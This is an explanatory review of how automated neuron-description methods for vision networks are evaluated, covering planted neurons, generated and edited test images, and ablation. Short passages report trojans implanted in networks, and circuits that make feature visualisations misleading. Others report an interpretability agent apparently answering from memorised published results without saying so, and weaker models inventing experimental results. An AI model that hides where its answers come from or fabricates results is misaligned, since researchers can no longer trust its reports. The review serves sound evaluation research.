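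An average of 0.45 combines exact matches, near misses and plain errors, so it does not mean that 45 per cent of the labels are right. The word list also limits how high the average can be. If "sea lion" is missing from the list, the best available answer may be "seal", which scores below 1. An accurate phrase with extra detail, such as "sea lions resting on rocks", may score lower than the bare noun, which could put describers that write free text at a disadvantage.

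The differences among the leaders are too small to rank them. SIEVE has a setting for how sharply a neuron must prefer its top images to count as having a clear function. When Ji and colleagues varied this setting from 4 to 12, SIEVE's MPNet score ranged from 0.442 to 0.455. They adopted 10, which gave the highest score. At 8, SIEVE scored 0.443, just behind CLIP-Dissect with the same words. On a second network, a ResNet-18 that classifies places, WWW had the best MPNet score, at 0.459.

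Output neurons are also unusually easy to describe from their top activations. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so if the classifier is accurate, nearly all of the 15 or 20 images that most activate the "sea lion" neuron will show sea lions, and a describer needs no other images. When a hidden unit responds to several concepts, as MILAN's dog-and-cupcake neuron does, its top images may not show all of those concepts.

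Ji and colleagues accept that the class-name test cannot work for descriptions of neurons in the layer before the output, and they use generated images to evaluate those instead. They also argue that some hidden neurons have no well-defined function, whereas every output neuron has an intended one.

Some direct evidence suggests that the ranking of describers changes with depth. Rott Shaham and colleagues made images to fit each describer's labels and measured how strongly they activated neurons of a ResNet-152. In the last block of layers, images for CLIP-Dissect's labels produced an average activation of 7.1, against 5.4 for MILAN's. In the block before it, MILAN was ahead, by 1.28 to 0.98. These averages cover only 30 and 25 neurons, so the reversal may be partly chance, but they don't support the idea that one ranking holds throughout a network.

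### Neurons built from an object detector

A planted neuron lets the researcher choose the function, including functions that no classifier has a label for. Rott Shaham and colleagues built theirs from two existing vision models. Grounded DINO takes a phrase such as "dog", draws a box around each image region that seems to match it, and scores each match. SAM then traces the outline of the object inside each box. The researchers discard boxes that score below fixed thresholds, merge the remaining outlines, and thicken them so that the result resembles a real neuron's activation map. The match score serves as the activation. A describer can treat the assembly like any other neuron, because it takes an image and returns a number and a highlighted region.

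The planted neurons follow three kinds of rule. In the table below, s_A is the detector's score for concept A on an image, or zero if the detector does not find A there.

| Rule | Example | Activation | Entries on the published list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concept | stripes | s_A | 45 |
| Either-or | dog or instrument | s_A or s_B if only one is present, (s_A + s_B)/2 if both are | 24 |
| Conditional | dog, if there is a leash | s_A if B is present, otherwise zero | 19 |

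The list has 88 entries, although Rott Shaham and colleagues give the total as 85. They took the concepts from people's annotations for MILAN, so the planted functions resemble what people have seen in real units. For example, MILAN's dog-and-cupcake neuron is roughly an either-or unit, and its neuron for grass near animals is a conditional one.

The either-or rule can mislead any describer that relies on top activations. A planted neuron's top images are the 15 photographs with the highest scores in a large captioned collection. If the detector is more confident about dogs than about instruments, all 15 may show dogs, with no sign that the neuron also responds to instruments.

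Another difficulty with conditional neurons is that many of the pairs on the list normally occur together, such as fish and water, or a suit and a tie. Almost every photograph of a fish has water in it, so "fish" and "fish in water" predict nearly the same activations. Only an unusual picture, such as a fish on a plate, would show that the water matters.

To score the descriptions, Rott Shaham and colleagues recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each judge saw the true label and two descriptions, and picked the one that matched the label better. For a neuron that responds to tails, for instance, one description was "fluffy and textured animal tails" and the other was "circular objects and animals". Eight interpretability researchers wrote descriptions for a quarter of the neurons, using the same experimental tools as MAIA.

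| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 0.73 |
| Human experts against MILAN | 0.83 |
| MAIA against human experts | 0.53 |

Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that judges slightly preferred MAIA's labels to the experts', but the sample is too small to support this. Ten judges compared labels for a quarter of the 85 neurons, or about 21, which gives roughly 210 choices. Even if these were all independent, the margin of error would be about 0.07 either way, so 0.53 is indistinguishable from a tie. The published intervals, at most 0.001 either way, are much too narrow for a sample this small. The sample does support MAIA's lead over MILAN. Even if the ten judges always agreed, so that each neuron counted as a single choice, its margin of error would be only about 0.09.

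These results pool the three kinds of rule, so they do not show whether MAIA found the second concept of either-or neurons or gained most of its lead on single concepts, which make up half the list. A forced choice also measures only which description is better. For the dog-or-instrument neuron, "dogs" would beat "furry textures" even though it misses half of the function.

MAIA also had help with the form of its answer. The researchers instructed it that a neuron might respond to several unrelated concepts and that it should join these with "OR", the same form they used for the either-or functions. One example in the instructions was "dogs OR cars OR birds", and the planted set includes a neuron for dogs or cars. The human experts worked from the same instructions, so comparing them with MAIA is fair in this respect. MILAN is a captioner that takes no instructions, so part of its deficit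 may come from having no guidance on the kind of answer the researchers wanted.

The method comes from FIND (function interpretation and description), a benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues published in 2023. Rott Shaham and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIND, describe the planted neurons as part of a wider effort to build test systems that mimic parts of trained networks. In FIND, an agent queries a non-visual function whose rule the researchers know, then describes it in words. A language model trained for the purpose compares the description with the function's true behaviour. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* reports that agents outperformed existing methods on FIND but still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. An absolute failure rate is more informative than a forced choice, though this one comes from 2023 models on non-visual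 tasks.

### Where planted neurons are easier than real ones

The true function of a planted neuron is whatever its detector does, which the label only summarizes. If a detector prompted with "dog" also responds to wolves, a describer that wrote "dogs and wolves" would be right about the unit, but judges would score it lower than one that wrote "dogs". Rott Shaham and colleagues checked by hand that the detector and segmenter could consistently pick out every concept on their list. This reduces the problem for ordinary images, but an agent like MAIA also generates strange images to test its ideas, and detectors are less predictable on those.

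The range of functions is also narrow. Grounded DINO and SAM cannot reproduce a unit that detects edges, or one that responds to the spoke-like pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. Real networks contain both kinds of unit, and both are among the hardest to describe. Planted units that respond only to things a detector can find by name therefore leave out many of the cases where a describer is likely to struggle.

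Planted neurons also respond too cleanly. Their thresholds set the activation to zero unless the detector finds the concept with some confidence. Apart from detector errors, every image that activates a "dog" neuron contains a dog, so the correct description fits the weakly activating images as well as the strongest ones. Oikarinen and Weng found that in real units, other concepts begin to appear further down the ranking. Good results on single-concept planted neurons therefore don't show that a describer avoids the main weakness of descriptions based on top activations.

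The either-or neurons are closer to real polysemantic units, but they combine concepts unrealistically. Suppose the detector gives a dog a score of 0.8 and a guitar in the same picture 0.4. The planted neuron's activation is 0.6, which is lower than for the dog alone. A real neuron adds up weighted inputs, so a second concept that excites it would normally raise its activation. An agent that learned how one kind of unit responds to combinations of concepts could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other kind.

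No neighbouring neurons share a planted neuron's function, and no later layers use its activation, so researchers can use it to test only claims about which inputs activate it.

Except for the detector's own errors, all these differences make planted neurons simpler than real ones. Poor results on a planted set, like MILAN's, are therefore strong evidence against a describer, while good results, like MAIA's, are weaker evidence in its favour.

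### Habits planted in trained networks

Researchers can keep the complexity of a real network by training it on data that give it a known bias. Rott Shaham and colleagues did this with Spawrious, a dataset of generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed tends to appear against its own kind of background, such as snow or jungle, but the pairings change in the test pictures. A network that has learned to recognise the background instead of the dog will do badly on the test.

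They trained a ResNet-18 on these pictures and took the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in its final hidden layer. MAIA experimented on each one, judged whether it responded to a single breed regardless of background, and kept 22. The researchers then trained a new classifier on those 22 neurons alone, still using the skewed pictures, and compared it with classifiers built on other selections of neurons.

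| Neurons used | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|
| All 512, original network | 73.1% |
| 22 at random from the 50 | 70.5% |
| 22 that a statistical method chose from the skewed data | 75.7% |
| 23 with MILAN captions about dogs | 78.6% |
| 23 chosen from GPT-4V captions of the top images | 69.0% |
| 22 that MAIA chose | 83.7% |
| 22 that the statistical method chose from balanced data | 86.5% |

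The most useful comparison is between the two selections that used GPT-4V, the vision-language model inside MAIA. The selected neurons did worse than the original network when GPT-4V only captioned top images, but much better when it could run experiments. This would be expected if top images mislead, since the top images of a neuron that responds to jungle backgrounds would be full of the breed that usually appears there.

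However, the researchers could not check whether any single judgment was correct. They knew that the network as a whole could be expected to rely on backgrounds, but they did not know which neurons did. MAIA also received definitions of the two kinds of neuron, while MILAN only produced captions, which the researchers sorted by hand.

Trojans have the same gap. A trojan is a hidden rule that someone trains into a network, such as assigning any picture that contains a certain small patch to a particular wrong class. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) implanted 12 trojans of three types and tested whether interpretability tools could help people discover them. They first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. These tools often failed to identify the trigger, even when given images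 that contained it. Casper and colleagues also tested methods that synthesise images without using a dataset, since a probe set may not include the trigger.

That last point also applies to describers. If a unit responds to both a trojan's patch and an ordinary concept, but no probe image contains the patch, the unit's top images will show only the ordinary concept. But the benchmark's ground truth links a trigger to the whole network's output, so a researcher would still have to find the units involved before checking their descriptions.

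In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues (2023) studied feature visualisations, which are images that an optimiser adjusts pixel by pixel to excite a unit as much as possible. They built small circuits into networks so that a unit's visualisation showed an arbitrary pattern they had chosen, unrelated to how the unit behaved on natural images. They also found that unaltered networks process visualisations very differently from natural images.

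None of the five main describers depends on optimised images of this kind, so the result doesn't directly refute them. However, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA both use generated images as evidence. A unit that responded differently to generated images than to photographs could cause similar errors in their descriptions, and a planted circuit would be a good way to test how easily this happens.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces a more recent benchmark, which tests descriptions of whole models. It consists of 130 models designed to depend on particular visual attributes, in 18 categories. The paper's agent did better when it checked its conclusions against the model's behaviour and ran new experiments if the two disagreed. The benchmark is larger and more varied than MAIA's set of units with known functions, but it tests explanations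 of a model's predictions, so its results apply only indirectly to descriptions of single units.

### Agents that guess or remember the answer

A test with published answers has another weakness when the describer contains a large language model, which may have been trained on those answers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found clear signs of this in language-model research. They built an agent around Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six tasks for which human researchers had already explained what the components of a network contribute. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent's explanations matched the human ones.

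The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but for one well-known task, Claude could list the components, their roles, and the layer and position of each without running any experiments. In that task, GPT-2 predicts who receives an object in a sentence about two people. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the answers. Claude's prior knowledge was hard to detect from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original study's terminology, and made mistakes in its explanations.

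Claude could sometimes guess a study's result without remembering the study. Given only a task that involves tracking which object is in which box, it produced an algorithm similar to the published one. Haklay and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of well-established behaviours in the field, which makes a plausible guess likely to be right.

To see how far the agent relied on its experiments, they corrupted the results. They mixed each true result with a randomly shuffled version of it,

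(1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result,

and raised α from 0 to 1. If the agent was working from memory, the noise should hardly matter. Its accuracy dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone cannot explain its performance. Below that level accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that the agent fell back on memory or that it could still see the pattern through the noise.

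Nobody appears to have run this test on describers of vision units, but it would be easy to adapt. A researcher could shuffle a planted neuron's activations across images and check whether the description was still correct. Memorisation probably doesn't explain MAIA's original results, because the same paper introduced the planted set, but language models trained since 2024 may well have the list of functions in their training data.

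Guessing is the more serious risk for the original results. Most of the planted functions are everyday nouns, and dogs appear in eight of the 88 entries. For a single-concept neuron, naming whatever the top images share will usually give the right answer, so an agent could score well without testing anything. Haklay and colleagues saw something like this when their agent, which made an average of 14 tool calls per component, did about as well as a simpler system that answered in one pass from a fixed set of results.

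Planted neurons have an advantage over the published human explanations that Haklay and colleagues used as a standard, because the researcher can at least inspect a planted neuron's rule. Some of the published explanations were doubtful. One study had described a component as attending to the previous word, but in a check on 150 passages, that word received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. Writing new rules after a model has been trained also takes little work, so a researcher can keep the rules private and replace them if they leak.

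Scores on a planted set apply only to the agent tested, including its language model. When Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with two weaker models of the time, LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both sometimes invented results. Gemini reported an activation of 14.21 for a nonexistent picture of a cat on the grass. Current models are far more capable, but developers continue to change MAIA's parts. The 2024 scores therefore do not establish the accuracy of labels from the compact version in *AnyBottle*. Testing that version on a new planted set would show how well it works, at least on simple functions.

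## Testing a description with new, generated and edited images

Researchers can't look up the function of an ordinary hidden unit, but they can test predictions based on its description. If a unit detects dog faces, new pictures of dog faces should activate it, and removing the dog's face from a picture should lower its activation. Researchers can test both predictions with an image generator and an image editor, without labelling any photographs.

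The first prediction is about precision, the share of images with the concept that activate the unit. The second is about whether the unit's response to a particular image depends on the concept. Testing these predictions doesn't measure recall, because a researcher who only makes pictures of dog faces never sees what else activates the unit.

SemanticLens, the method in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, scores labels without any new images. It takes crops of about 30 images that activate a unit most, converts them into CLIP embeddings and averages these into one vector ϑ. The score is

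label score = cos(label, ϑ) − cos(empty prompt, ϑ),

where the second term removes the similarity that comes from the wording of the prompt. The unit gets the best-scoring label on a fixed list, or no label if the score is too low. This is quick, but it measures only how well the label fits the top activations.

### From a description to a score

CoSy, the framework by Kopf and colleagues, tests descriptions on generated pictures in three steps:

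1. Put the description into a prompt that begins "realistic photo of a close up of", and generate 50 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL. For networks that classify places, the prompt begins "photo of", because close-ups suit objects better than scenes.
2. Run the network on these pictures and on a control set, usually the validation photographs of the dataset on which the network was trained. Average each activation map to get one number per image.
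3. Compare the two lists of activations.

If the control activations are a₁ to aₙ and those for the generated pictures b₁ to bₘ, the first score is

AUC = (number of pairs with aᵢ < bⱼ) / (n × m).

The first score, AUC, is the chance that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does, so an irrelevant description would score 0.5. NeuronEval calls this metric inverse AUC. The second score is the mean activation difference (MAD), divided here by the standard deviation of the control activations. It can keep rising after AUC has reached its maximum of 1.

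The method works only if networks respond to generated pictures much as they do to photographs. Kopf and colleagues checked this by comparing how 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet classifiers responded to generated and real pictures of each neuron's class. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. This is reassuring after Geirhos and colleagues' findings on optimised images, although it covers only output neurons.

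The researchers then compared CoSy's scores for each neuron's true class name with its scores for randomly drawn names. True names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the classifier, and random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. Average MAD was 6.5 to 13.1 for true names and close to zero for random ones. CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct description from an irrelevant one. But a random name is usually far from correct, like "submarine" for a neuron that detects coffee mugs. The test doesn't show whether CoSy can distinguish closely related descriptions, such as "zebra" and "stripes" or "dog" and "pet".

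Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare describers on 50 random neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. One of the describers, INVERT, is a 2023 method by some of the same researchers. It picks the dataset label that best separates strongly activating photographs from the rest. The table gives the average AUC.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
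| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The researchers acknowledge that INVERT's narrow lead on most networks may reflect the choice of metric, since INVERT chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect had the best MAD scores on all four convolutional networks.

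MILAN's CoSy scores are close to chance, perhaps partly because it often produces descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator cannot reliably draw. Kopf and colleagues argue that a description should be understandable, so a vague one deserves a low score. This is fair for "similar patterns", but "white areas" is easy to understand, and some units may well respond to white areas. A low CoSy score can therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that the generated images don't match it.

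The same ambiguity affects comparisons between layers. In a ResNet-18, all the describers generally scored lower on earlier layers, where units tend to respond to colours and textures. Such patterns are hard both to describe and to generate from a description.

### A describer that discards its failures

Ji and colleagues built the generated-picture test into their describer, SIEVE, so that it can reject labels before anyone sees them. It has three stages:

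1. **Select.** Divide the unit's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation. If the ratio is above 10, the unit responds much more to some images than to most, and SIEVE keeps its top 20 images. Otherwise it leaves the unit out.
2. **Hypothesise.** Crop each image to the region where the unit is most active and group similar crops together. For each group, choose the two entries on a word list with the highest average CLIP similarity.
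3. **Verify.** Generate pictures of each entry and measure how many of them strongly activate the unit.

The measure in the last stage is the activation rate,

activation rate = (generated pictures with activation above T) / (all generated pictures),

where T is the level that only 1 per cent of probe images exceed. SIEVE drops every label whose rate is below the average for all labels, then recomputes the average from those that remain.

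The grouping stage allows a unit with two kinds of top image to receive two descriptions. Verification can also expose a label that fits the top images only by coincidence. For one ResNet-18 neuron, the top images suggested both small round whiskers and a curly, dense coat. The activation rate was 0.98 for pictures of the coat but only 0.26 for the whiskers.

Average activation rates for the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 were as follows.

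| Describer | Source of words | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | 45.0% |
| MILAN | Its own captioner | 46.1% |
| FALCON | Captions from the web | 46.3% |
| WWW | 3,000 common words | 50.2% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 57.9% |
| SIEVE | 3,000 common words | 86.3% |

SIEVE's lead is much larger here than on output neurons, where it was about level with CLIP-Dissect. But SIEVE discards labels that score low on the same measure used to evaluate it in the table. Suppose a describer writes 100 labels, half with an activation rate of 20 per cent and half with 90 per cent, for an average of 55 per cent. Discarding every label below that average raises the average to 90 per cent without improving any label.

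Ji and colleagues also ran SIEVE without some of its stages, which indicates how much the filtering matters. Without verification, the rate was 72.9 per cent. That is well above CLIP-Dissect's, but SIEVE was still leaving out units without a sharp preference, which are probably the hardest to describe. With none of the three stages, the rate was 45.6 per cent, about the same as Network Dissection's.

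The filter is useful in practice because leaving a unit unlabelled can be better than labelling it wrongly. But Ji and colleagues don't report how many units and labels survived, or how the other describers would score after the same filtering, and readers need both to judge the result. The procedure also appears to use the same generated pictures to choose labels and to score them, so labels that passed by luck raise the average. Scoring the chosen labels on a second set of pictures would remove this bias.

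The activation rates are also hard to reconcile with CoSy's results. Ji and colleagues report an average rate of 46 per cent for MILAN on the layer where Kopf and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.44. But if 46 per cent of a unit's generated pictures exceed a level that 99 per cent of photographs do not, its AUC must be at least 0.46 × 0.99, or about 0.46, even if every other generated picture ranks below every photograph. The two teams may have used different neurons, prompts or versions of MILAN, any of which could explain the conflict. Scores from different generated-picture tests should not be combined into one ranking.

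### Searching for the words that excite a unit most

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures to guide the search for a description, instead of only testing the result. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five whose photographs most activate the unit and five chosen at random. It generates five pictures for each name and scores the name by the unit's average activation on them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, takes the list of names and scores and proposes a new concept, which LINE scores in the same way and adds to the list. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts. LINE then returns the concept on the list with the highest score.

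For neuron 1255 of a ResNet-50 trained on places, the best starting names were "pool table", with a score of 0.88, and "dumbbell", with 0.72. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the neuron's label. On average, the selected label came from the language model for about a quarter of neurons and from the starting names for the rest.

CoSy also uses Stable Diffusion XL, so Zaigrajew and colleagues recognised that LINE might score well by exploiting the way the benchmark makes its pictures. They repeated the search with another generator, FLUX, and added a test that uses only photographs. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, rates how well a label fits each photograph in a validation set, and the test score is the correlation between these ratings and the unit's activations. The table gives averages over 100 neurons from each of six networks.

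| Describer | CoSy AUC | CoSy MAD | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE, starting names only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

Changing the generator lowered LINE's CoSy scores but left it ahead of the other describers, so sharing a generator with CoSy explains only a small part of its lead. Choosing the best of ten starting class names by their generated pictures gives an AUC of 0.90, already above the other methods. The ten rounds of proposals raise this to 0.95 but barely change the correlation.

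All the correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.047 means that a straight-line prediction from the label would explain about 0.2 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation. The correlations are probably low partly because SigLIP's ratings are a noisy substitute for knowing whether a concept is present. Even so, a description with a near-perfect CoSy score may be a poor guide to how the unit responds across ordinary photographs. Among LINE's own labels, AUC and MAD were only weakly related to the correlation score.

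The ranking of the describers changes too. Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC in the table, partly because a software fault affected it on transformers. But its labels had higher correlations than LINE's on both networks trained on places (0.064 against 0.051 on ResNet-18, and 0.057 against 0.036 on ResNet-50).

The vocabulary a describer chooses from also affects its score. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that the original CoSy comparison had added the datasets' class names to the describers' usual vocabularies. When they removed the class names, CLIP-Dissect's AUC on the ImageNet ResNet-50 was 0.87, compared with 0.95 in the original, and INVERT's was 0.88, compared with 0.96. They tested a different sample of neurons, so the class names may not account for the whole drop.

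### Why narrow descriptions do well

Tests with generated images fail to reject descriptions that are too narrow. CoSy's two metrics showed this weakness in the missing-labels test. For the unit that responds to pets, "dog" would get a top score even though it leaves out cats.

Searching for the description with the highest score makes the problem worse. Suppose the unit's activation is 1 for dogs and 0.6 for cats. If images generated from the word "pet" are half dogs and half cats, their average activation is 0.8. A method that maximises average activation will choose "dog", which averages 1, over "pet", the correct description.

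For neuron 1255, "pool table" had the second-highest score of any concept LINE tried, but the final label, "weightlifting", doesn't indicate that pool tables also activate the neuron. The language model summarized both as "table-based exercise", which scored only 0.66. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE may focus on just one meaning of a unit that has several.

The control photographs do little to reveal what a narrow description leaves out, because too few of them show cats. If 2 per cent of the control photographs show cats, and every one of them activates the unit more than the generated dogs do, AUC falls by only 0.02. Kopf and colleagues similarly found that scores hardly changed when they removed photographs of the true class from the control set.

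When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined LINE's three best concepts with "AND", the average correlation on photographs rose from 0.047 to 0.072, which suggests that single labels omitted much of what activates the units. CoSy's AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. INVERT's correlation also rose, from 0.024 to 0.051, when it could combine three labels. Some of the added concepts are near-synonyms, so part of the gain may come from giving SigLIP more words to match.

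Generated pictures of a concept can also lack variety, because image generators tend to draw typical examples. Fifty pictures of a dog may all show a whole dog in good light. To counter this, LINE varies the camera angle and lighting in its prompts, but for abstract concepts these changes often affected the picture more than the concept did.

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, emphasise the opposite kind of evidence, from images without the concept. Their method, concept induction, uses formal logic to choose labels from a hierarchy of about two million categories derived from Wikipedia. They applied it to a convolutional network that classifies scenes. If a neuron labelled "sky" responds consistently to images of the sky, they argue, a researcher must also test it on images that show only other things, such as rivers and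 skyscrapers. (They call the first property recall and the second precision, the reverse of NeuronEval's usage.)

A label can pass the first test easily and still not describe most of the images that activate the neuron. For example, a neuron labelled "sky" might be active on 90 per cent of images with sky and 40 per cent of images without it. If one image in five shows sky, then 18 per cent of all images activate the neuron and show sky, while 32 per cent activate it without showing sky. Only 36 per cent of the images that activate the neuron would then show sky.

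Dalal and colleagues give each label what they call an error margin, which is the chance that an image that activates the neuron belongs under the label. They checked these figures statistically using data from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. They don't find activations outside the label surprising, since a network may encode information in groups of neurons that are active together, each of which also responds to other things. An error margin shows the user how often activating images fall outside the label, which an average activation on generated images does not.

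### When the pictures are wrong

A test with generated pictures can also fail a correct description. In a ResNet-18 trained on places, LINE, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT independently labelled one neuron "swim suit", "swimwear" and "swimsuit". LINE's own pictures of swimsuits gave an average activation of 5.5, about twice the 99th percentile for photographs. Yet CoSy gave the three labels AUCs of 0.42, 0.29 and 0.50, no better than chance. Since the labels agree and LINE's pictures confirmed them, the problem probably lay in CoSy's pictures.

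Ambiguous words can cause a similar failure. LINE labelled a ResNet-50 neuron "organ", an ImageNet class name for the musical instrument. The label did well in LINE's own search but had a CoSy AUC of 0.52. LINE and CoSy use different prompts, and a close-up of "organ" could just as well show a heart. The generator receives only the word, without the neuron's top images, which would show a person the intended meaning.

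Such errors are easy to spot by looking at the pictures, which LINE keeps for this purpose. Its pictures for "weighted axis", one of the failed proposals for neuron 1255, show that the generator could not draw the concept. But few people will check fifty pictures for each of thousands of units, so a benchmark average is likely to include many of these errors.

Subject matter that the image generator handles poorly can lower the scores of a whole network's descriptions. Ji and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, and the generated pictures differed visibly from the real ones in viewpoint and texture. CLIP-Dissect's activation rate was 43 per cent on this network and 57 per cent on a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs of places. SIEVE's rates were 75 and 84 per cent. The lower rates reflect the quality of the descriptions as well as the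 pictures, because the describers' CLIP models are also less reliable on satellite images. Zaigrajew and colleagues give medical imaging as another field where the language model and the generator may both handle the concepts poorly.

### Removing the concept from an image

Editing a photograph avoids some of these problems, because most of the picture stays real. It also tests the second prediction, that a unit should become less active when the concept disappears from the image. Unlike ablation, editing leaves the unit unchanged.

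Zaigrajew and colleagues used edited images to test LINE's labels for neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on places. They took photographs that strongly activated a neuron and used Qwen-Image-Edit, an image-editing model, to remove the object named in the label while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding neurons almost to zero. Altering or removing a barometer reduced the activation of a third neuron.

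These examples support the labels, but they don't show how often labels pass, because the researchers chose neurons that were strongly associated with their labels and reported individual cases instead of a success rate. They also report problems with the edits. For two neurons, the editor failed to remove the object from some images. In another case it altered unrelated features, and the activation rose for one of that neuron's six images. Edited images sometimes had a different resolution from the originals, which may have lowered activations artificially, an effect the researchers noticed when they edited more images. Someone therefore has to inspect every edit, and when the activation doesn't change as expected, either the label or the editor could be the cause.

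To help separate these causes, the researcher could remove an unrelated object of about the same size from the same photograph, using the same editor. If the activation fell just as much, the editing process would be a more likely explanation than the missing concept. The experiment with volcanoes and trains has no such control.

Removing an object from an image can confirm the wrong label, even when the edit is perfect. Removing a zebra also removes its stripes, so a unit that detects stripes will behave exactly as a zebra detector would. An agent such as MAIA can request edits that separate the two, but only if its hypotheses include stripes as a possible cause.

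Removal can miss the same error as generation. If a researcher edits only photographs of dogs, the pet unit will become inactive every time the dog disappears, and the description "dog" will pass again. Starting from a random sample of all the images that activate the unit would expose the error, because some would contain no dog to remove.

### What silences a neuron

All the tests so far concern what makes a unit active. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of what makes a neuron most active and what makes it least active. The study covered 438 neurons in monkey V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate area. It used digital twins, which are networks trained to predict the recorded responses of individual neurons, so no monkey saw the new pictures.

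For each neuron, the team ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and took the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned both groups and condensed each group's captions into a description. The image generator Imagen 4.0 made new pictures from the descriptions, and a program rotated, scaled and shifted each one to find the arrangement with the strongest effect. The table shows how often a neuron's response to its best picture fell within the most extreme 5 per cent of its responses to photographs, and how often this happened with random images after the same adjustments.

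| Area | Description of | Neurons | From descriptions | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | What activates it | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | What suppresses it | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | What activates it | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | What suppresses it | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

These percentages are not comparable with SIEVE's activation rates, because Lad and colleagues count a neuron as a success if its best picture passes the threshold, whereas an activation rate counts every picture. Their random baseline shows how much of the success comes from the spatial search alone, and a similar control would be useful in tests of vision models too.

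Descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons may have done poorly because the relevant features include precise orientations and spacings, which are hard to put into words. Descriptions of what activates the same neurons did much better, so success in describing what activates a neuron does not guarantee that what suppresses it is equally easy to describe.

For artificial units, this two-sided test is possible only when the unit's usual activation is high enough to fall. Lad and colleagues excluded neurons that are almost silent for most images, and many units in vision models are like this. For the others, describing what lowers the activation would add a prediction that CoSy, SIEVE and LINE do not test.

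Success at both extremes of the response range does not test the middle or guarantee that the generated images vary within a concept. One V4 neuron responded to round, glossy, eye-like shapes on backgrounds of any colour. The generated images had the eye-like shape and drove the twin to extreme responses, but they did not fully reflect the neuron's invariance to background colour.

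## Switching a described unit off or on

The tests so far, such as the photo edits by Zaigrajew and colleagues, change the image and record how the unit responds. To test an output-based claim, which describes how the unit affects the network's answer, a researcher keeps the image the same and changes the unit.

As before, a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, r(x) the rest of its layer and g the later layers. If z is the replacement value, the unit's effect is

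effect on x = g(a(x), r(x)) − g(z, r(x)).

To predict this number from a label such as "snow", the researcher also has to assume something about how the network uses the unit, for example that a snow detector in a scene classifier should raise the score for "ski resort" and not change the score for "bedroom". Either the label or the assumption can be wrong while the other is right.

| | Ablation lowers the "ski resort" score | Ablation leaves the score unchanged |
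|---|---|---|
| Snow activates the unit, and little else does | The unit detects snow, and the network uses it to recognise ski resorts | The unit detects snow, but the network ignores it or has other snow detectors |
| Many other things activate the unit | The unit detects any large white area, which also helps with ski resorts | The unit detects something else, such as curtains |

Someone who saw only the ablation results would accept the incorrect label in the bottom-left cell and reject the correct label in the top-right cell.

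A description of what activates a neuron may not predict how that neuron affects the classifier's answer. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports a neuron whose MILAN description mentions both animals and vehicles, and whose connections to the output layer strongly influence the answers "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the classifier answered "amphibian", which would be hard to predict from the word "vehicle". The pasted vehicle also changed the activations of other neurons, so the example only suggests that this neuron caused the answer.

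### Choosing a replacement value

Zero ablation sets z to 0. For a unit that is inactive on most images, 0 is an ordinary value that indicates the concept is absent. If a unit's activation always stays near some other level, 0 is abnormal, and later layers may rely on the usual level as a constant.

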